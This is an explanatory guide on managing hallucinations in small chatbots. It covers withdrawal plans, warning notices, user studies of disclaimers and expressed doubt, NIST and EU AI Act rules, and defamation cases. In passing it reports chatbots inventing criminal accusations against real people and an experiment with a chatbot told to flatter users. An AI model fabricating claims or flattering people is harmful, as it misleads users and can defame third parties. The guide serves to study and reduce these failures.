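Gemma 4 was also the first Gemma released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows any kind of use. A developer is therefore free to build a general question-answering service on the smallest version, although Google had described the earlier models as "not meant for factual assistance". Google made the two larger Gemma 4 models available in AI Studio about five months after removing their predecessor. *How to use Gemma 4 with the Gemini API* (Schmid) shows how to connect them to Google Search. The two smallest models run in an app on the user's device, where someone without a signal can't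 search the web.

Ai2's Olmicro, from November 2026, is a family of base models, so whoever fine-tunes one into a chatbot has to test the result for fabrication.

### A procedure for withdrawal

The developer should write down the conditions for withdrawal before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to defend the chatbot.

| What happens | What to do at once |
|---|---|
| The chatbot invents an accusation against a named person, or gives a dangerous instruction such as a wrong dose | Block that kind of question, and close the demo if the block fails when tested |
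| A weekly sample contains more errors than the agreed limit | Check a larger sample, and go back to an earlier version if it confirms the rise |
| The filter or the document search stops working | Decline all factual questions until it works again |
| Many people use the chatbot for something it was not built for | Narrow the interface or restrict access |
| The maker can no longer pay for hosting or monitoring | Announce a closing date |

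The weekly limit on errors should allow for chance. If 12% of answers were wrong in testing, a weekly sample of 200 answers should contain about 24 errors, with a standard deviation of 4.6. At that error rate, the count would exceed a limit of 33 by chance roughly once a year. If the true error rate rose to 20%, the count would exceed the limit in almost nine weeks out of ten.

One confirmed case of a serious false answer is enough to act on without such a calculation. The developer should not dismiss a report just because the chatbot answers correctly when asked again. If the chatbot gives the false answer 1% of the time, 20 attempts have only an 18% chance of reproducing it, and a 95% chance takes about 300 attempts.

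One named person, with a deputy, should have the authority to close the demo without asking anyone. The Galactica team said it was overstretched at launch, which is a good reason to choose someone who isn't also fixing the model. The demo can stay closed until a second person, ideally one who did not build the chatbot, has tested the repair on the original question, reworded versions of it and similar questions about other people.

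To be able to explain the failure, the team should save the exact weights, chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and filters before changing anything, together with the question, the answer and any retrieved passages. Conversation logs can contain personal details, so the team should keep the relevant exchanges, restrict who can read them and delete the rest on a fixed date. The team should also count the false answers it finds and publish the total.

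Developers who rely on the model may need time to save their work. VentureBeat asked Google whether existing Gemma projects in AI Studio were safe and got no clear answer. If the danger comes mainly from the public chat page, the maker can close the page immediately, keep the API open for a stated period, and warn every registered developer.

The notice to users should give the dates and version affected, the kind of question that produced false answers, and what they should do about answers they have already used. For the harbour chatbot, it might read: "Between 3 and 9 May, this chatbot gave wrong opening dates for some lighthouses. Please check any date you copied." If the chatbot made a false claim about a person, the maker should also contact that person.

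If the weights are public, the maker should mark the faulty version as withdrawn on its download page, post a corrected version beside it and ask other hosting sites to do the same. The maker should also make clear in the notice that copies already downloaded will keep giving the same false answers until users replace those copies.

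## Writing warnings and documentation

Suppose a developer tests a harbour chatbot and finds that one in five of the opening dates it gives is wrong. The developer can warn people about this in four places, each with different readers.

A model card states a model's uses, test results and limits, as described by its maker. Its readers are mostly developers choosing a model, and people who use the finished chatbot rarely see it. Google's cards for the Gemma family warn that the models are "not knowledge bases". More practically, Liquid AI's card for its LFM2 models advises against using them for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. Stanford's card for Alpaca did not mention false answers.

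OpenAI's terms of use tell users not to rely on output as a "sole source of truth or factual information", but few users read terms of use before asking a question. The main readers are lawyers, who usually consult them after something has gone wrong.

A standing notice in the interface reaches everyone who opens the chat, at least the first time. ChatGPT's notice reads, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

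The last place for a warning is the answer itself, as in "I'm not sure, but I think keepers first lit the lamp in 1871." Users read it as they decide whether to believe the date. It is also the only one of the four warnings that can distinguish a date the model recalls from one it guessed.

### Whether standing notices work

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses in three deliberately ambiguous cases. They then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

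This null result is weaker than the title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice only about half as much weight as people did in earlier studies of advice-taking, so a warning had little trust to reduce. Because both diagnoses fitted each case, the trial could not show whether the notice helps people reject wrong advice in particular.

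Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did measure that. They recruited 400 crowdworkers to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. About half the advice was good and half was bad. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. The table covers only the logic questions, and only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

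| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

People who saw plain advice followed it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.2. With the reminder, the rates were 71% and 44%, a ratio of 1.6. The reminder was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio, but this was one of many comparisons, and people's final answers did not become significantly more accurate. The reminder also did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

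Bo and colleagues excluded questions whose answers people either know or don't, such as when a lighthouse opened. Each participant saw at most four reminders in a session of about ten minutes. The researchers warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the reminders.

A warning can also change what people think of a chatbot without reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was flattering them, and others saw one that also described the harm flattery can do. The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot but did not reduce its effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The experiment tested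 flattery, not false facts, but a typical accuracy notice appears in a similar place and also has to change more than people's opinion of the chatbot.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explain how this can happen by separating three things that studies often mix together:

- scepticism, which means recognising that an answer may be wrong;
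- verification, which means checking it against another source;
- reliance, which means letting it affect a decision.

A traveller may doubt a date given by a chatbot and still copy it into a diary because checking takes too long. In one study in the review, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false statements.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, and in one study it helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. But no study in the review compared risky and less risky topics in the same experiment, so the evidence for warnings about particular topics is still limited.

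*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some further support for being specific. In its experiment, telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive. A label saying only that the chatbot was an AI told most people nothing new, since 98% of those who saw no label already knew. However, only 79% of participants later recalled the chatbot's stated intention correctly, while 98% recalled the AI label.

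### Doubt in the answer

A model's probabilities often provide a useful signal of its uncertainty, but its explanations can hide that signal from readers. To measure how much is lost, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They then compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence.

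The main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The three models scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

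Steyvers and colleagues also had the models word their answers with different degrees of confidence. They then matched the wording to the model's internal confidence p with a simple rule:

- "I am not sure" if p is at or below a lower threshold, θ₁;
- "I am somewhat sure" if p is between θ₁ and θ₂;
- "I am sure" if p is above the upper threshold, θ₂.

This brought people's confidence closer to the models' accuracy and helped them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated the rule by selecting responses whose wording happened to match, so nobody used a chatbot that followed it throughout.

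Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and the matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. People could tell that the model was probably wrong, but most lacked the knowledge to choose a better answer. Likewise, a traveller with no signal who reads "I'm not sure" can leave out the date but has no way to look up the right one.

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 participants eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were wrong for half the questions. In two of those groups, a random half of the answers expressed doubt.

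| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI, sometimes "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, sometimes "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording made a significant difference compared with the AI that expressed no doubt. Even with that wording, the AI didn't help overall, since people with no AI did about as well. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people answered only 33% of the questions correctly, compared with 65% for people with no AI.

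Because Kim and colleagues placed the doubt at random, it gave no information about which answers were wrong. It still helped, probably because the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, doubt raised the share of correct answers by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those exploratory figures held for other systems, random doubt would help only when the share of wrong answers, e, satisfied

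8.4·e > 3.0·(1 − e)

which means when e is above about 26%. For a chatbot with 10% wrong answers, adding doubt at random would cost about two correct answers per 100 questions. The developer of a fairly accurate chatbot therefore has to place doubt on the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

The wording also matters. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that the phrase introducing a model's trivia answer affected how often people used the answer instead of looking it up themselves.

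| Phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The reported shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so a gap of a few points means little. But the gap between "not sure" and "pretty sure" is very large. A developer who wants people to check a date should have the chatbot say plainly that it isn't sure.

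Percentages are more precise but harder to interpret. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users, who interpreted confidence scores in different ways. Some took 85% as the chance that the whole answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer.

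Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence scores and source labels had a small effect on people's opinion of the chatbot before they learned whether the answer was right, and none afterwards. The experiment measured opinions such as trust and perceived accuracy, so it does not show whether the labels led anyone to check an answer. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever label they saw.

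The chatbot should express doubt based on a measured signal, because models tend to overstate their confidence, as *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found. If only 60% of test answers below some level of internal confidence are right, the chatbot can say "I'm not sure" or abstain whenever its confidence is below that level.

Abstaining is often safer on questions the model mostly gets wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants answered six film questions that were hard for people and likely to make the model fabricate. Participants who could consult the model were less willing to say they did not know, even when its advice was wrong and the researchers paid them for accuracy. A fabricated answer can therefore replace a user's own sensible "I don't know".

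### The cost of warning about everything

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 120 of them wrong, and users have time to check only 200. If every answer carries the same warning, users have to pick at random and find about 24 of the errors. If the developer instead flags the 200 least certain answers, and 80 of those are wrong, users who check the flagged answers find all 80 but miss the other 40.

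A warning on every answer may also lose its effect. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers on AI answers that draws comparisons with finance and medicine, notes that people may stop noticing a message they see repeatedly, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

Expressed doubt can also make people less willing to use a chatbot again. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw first-person doubt rated their willingness at an average of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw none. This reluctance might be reasonable if the chatbot is wrong half the time, but it would be a loss if it were usually right.

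*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot answers to medical questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the later figures cover several companies' models, so the size of the fall depends partly on which models the researchers included.

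The evidence for general warnings is weak, so losing a routine "I am not a doctor" may do little harm. The pattern across subjects is more worrying. Specific warnings should cover errors such as a wrong dose, but answers about medication safety and drug interactions had disclaimers only 2.5% of the time, less often than answers about emergencies (4.8%) or test results (5.2%).

### What NIST and the EU ask for

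The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1) in July 2024. The profile uses "confabulation" for false content that a system presents with confidence. The term also covers output that contradicts the prompt or the system's earlier statements, so it applies to a chatbot that misreports the date in a leaflet it was given as well as one that invents a date from memory.

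NIST's profile advises developers to check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch, and warns them against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. Alpaca's documentation falls short of that advice because it gives one wrong capital as its example and no error rate. The profile does not set an acceptable error rate.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is law. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and to tell developers who build on a model about its capabilities and limitations. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but they have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

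Small models can fall on either side of the line. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model that generates text as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × training tokens

For Ai2's largest Olmicro model, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.5 × 10²², just under the threshold. A model with 4 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would need about 1.3 × 10²³, just over it. The threshold is only a guide, and the Commission also considers what a model can do.

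If a provider releases a model under a free and open licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, the Act does not require the technical documentation or the information for other developers. This exemption does not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The copyright policy and data summary are still compulsory. Providers of most small open models therefore do not have to produce the document in which a developer would expect to find a hallucination rate.

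Someone who fine-tunes another company's model usually doesn't take on the duties of a model provider. Under the guidelines, they do so only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. A run like Alpaca's uses thousands of times less compute than that threshold.

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, separately requires the maker of the finished chatbot to ensure that people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Small and open-source chatbots are not exempt. The article does not require a warning that answers may be false, so the maker can comply just by telling users that the chatbot is an AI system, which most of them already know.

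The Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, to state how accurate the systems are. A harbour chatbot is not in that category, but its developer can voluntarily do the same.

### Warnings in court

The best-known case in which a warning helped a chatbot's maker is *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. Tedone (2026) reports in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary, which falsely connected the radio host Mark Walters with embezzlement. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

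The court first refused to dismiss the case. After both sides had exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that she did so for three independent reasons. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes this to both the disclaimers that ChatGPT sometimes gives inaccurate information and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output.

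The other two reasons were that Walters had not shown fault by OpenAI and could not recover damages. On the question of fault, Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says it argued that the company was not negligent because it led the industry in reducing hallucinations and made great efforts to warn users about those that remained. The firm says the judge adopted all its arguments.

Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) notes that the court refused to make a company automatically liable for every hallucination. That is much narrower than permission to publish anything under a disclaimer. The decision comes from a state trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere. The court's first reason also depended on Riehl doubting the accusation. If he had believed and published it, the disclaimer would have been a weaker defence.

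The court in a later American case has not yet addressed that question. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google, alleging that its Bard chatbot had spread false accusations of sexual assault, among other things. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge let the case go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Judge Meghan Adams applied ordinary defamation rules and left the new questions about AI for later, so the ruling does not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, and settled that case in 2025.

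German courts have been less favourable to platforms. *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (MediaPost, June 2026) reported that a court had held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and that Google was contesting the ruling. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reported that by October two German courts had treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. If other courts agree, a general notice will probably offer little protection, just as a newspaper could not excuse a false accusation by printing "articles may contain mistakes" on every page.

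Warnings may do even less for an organisation that answers questions about its own services. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after its website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and it did not accept correct information elsewhere on the website as an excuse. A link to the official fees may therefore not excuse a harbour authority whose chatbot quotes the wrong ones.

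European data-protection law adds another risk because it requires personal data to be accurate. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said that Holmen was convicted of murdering two of his children, and had mixed this with true details about his family and home town. The group argued that a small disclaimer does not remove the duty to be accurate. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model.

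That complaint states noyb's position and is not a ruling. An earlier complaint, which noyb filed in Austria in 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth that ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data. The maker of a small chatbot has the same problem, because a person's birthday is not stored as a single entry in the weights. Blocking questions about people is more reliable than promising to correct the answers later.

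### Rewriting a vague notice

Harbour Guide is an invented chatbot with 4 billion parameters that answers questions offline. Its first notice reads, "Harbour Guide may make mistakes." To write a better notice, the developer tests the version that users will get on 600 questions from trial users.

| Topic | Questions | Answered | Wrong | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a harbour is and what it is used for | 200 | 190 | 8 | 4% |
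| Fuel, moorings and other facilities | 200 | 140 | 21 | 15% |
| Opening dates | 200 | 90 | 18 | 20% |

Overall, 47 of the 420 answers are wrong, or 11%. That average would make dates look safer than they are and locations look riskier, so the notice should name the weak topics:

> "Harbour Guide answers from memory. In our tests, 1 in 5 of its opening dates and 1 in 7 of its answers about fuel and moorings were wrong. Please check these with the harbour office. Tap the flag to report a wrong answer."

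The notice gives errors as a share of answers given, because its reader has just received an answer. The developer should also avoid false precision. With 18 errors in 90 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 29%, so "1 in 5" is precise enough.

People will stop reading this notice too, so the chatbot should repeat the relevant part in the answers it applies to. An answer with an uncertain date could read: "I'm not sure, but I think keepers first lit the lamp in 1871. Please check this with the harbour office." An answer about where the harbour is doesn't need a warning. If testing shows that most dates in the least certain group are wrong, the chatbot should leave out all dates in that group.

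The model card can hold the details that do not fit on a phone screen:

> "We tested Harbour Guide 4B, version 1.2, compressed to 4 bits, in November 2026 on 600 questions from trial users, without documents or search. It answered 420 and got 47 wrong. Two people checked every answer against harbour records. We did not test questions about people, tides or safety at sea, and the app blocks them. Downloaded copies do not include that block. If you fine-tune or compress this model, it will need testing again, because these figures may no longer apply."

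The card should also include the table of results by topic, the system prompt and sampling settings, and a few typical wrong answers. The terms of use can repeat the limits, but the limits shouldn't appear only there.

The report button should send the question, the answer and the version number, after asking the user's permission. Since many users will be offline, the app has to store the report until the phone has a connection. A report of a false claim about a named person should go straight to whoever can shut down the chatbot. The developer should tell users how soon someone reads the reports, because they are unlikely to keep sending them if nothing seems to happen.

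The developer should test the notice as well as the chatbot. They could show one group of trial users the vague version and another the specific one, and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong answers. They should count how many wrong answers people accept and also how many right ones they reject, because a notice that makes people distrust everything doesn't help them. If 60% of people accept a particular wrong answer under the vague notice and 45% do under the specific one, a test with 200 people in each group has about an 85% chance of detecting the difference. The developer has to measure the error rates again and update the notice for each new version of the model.
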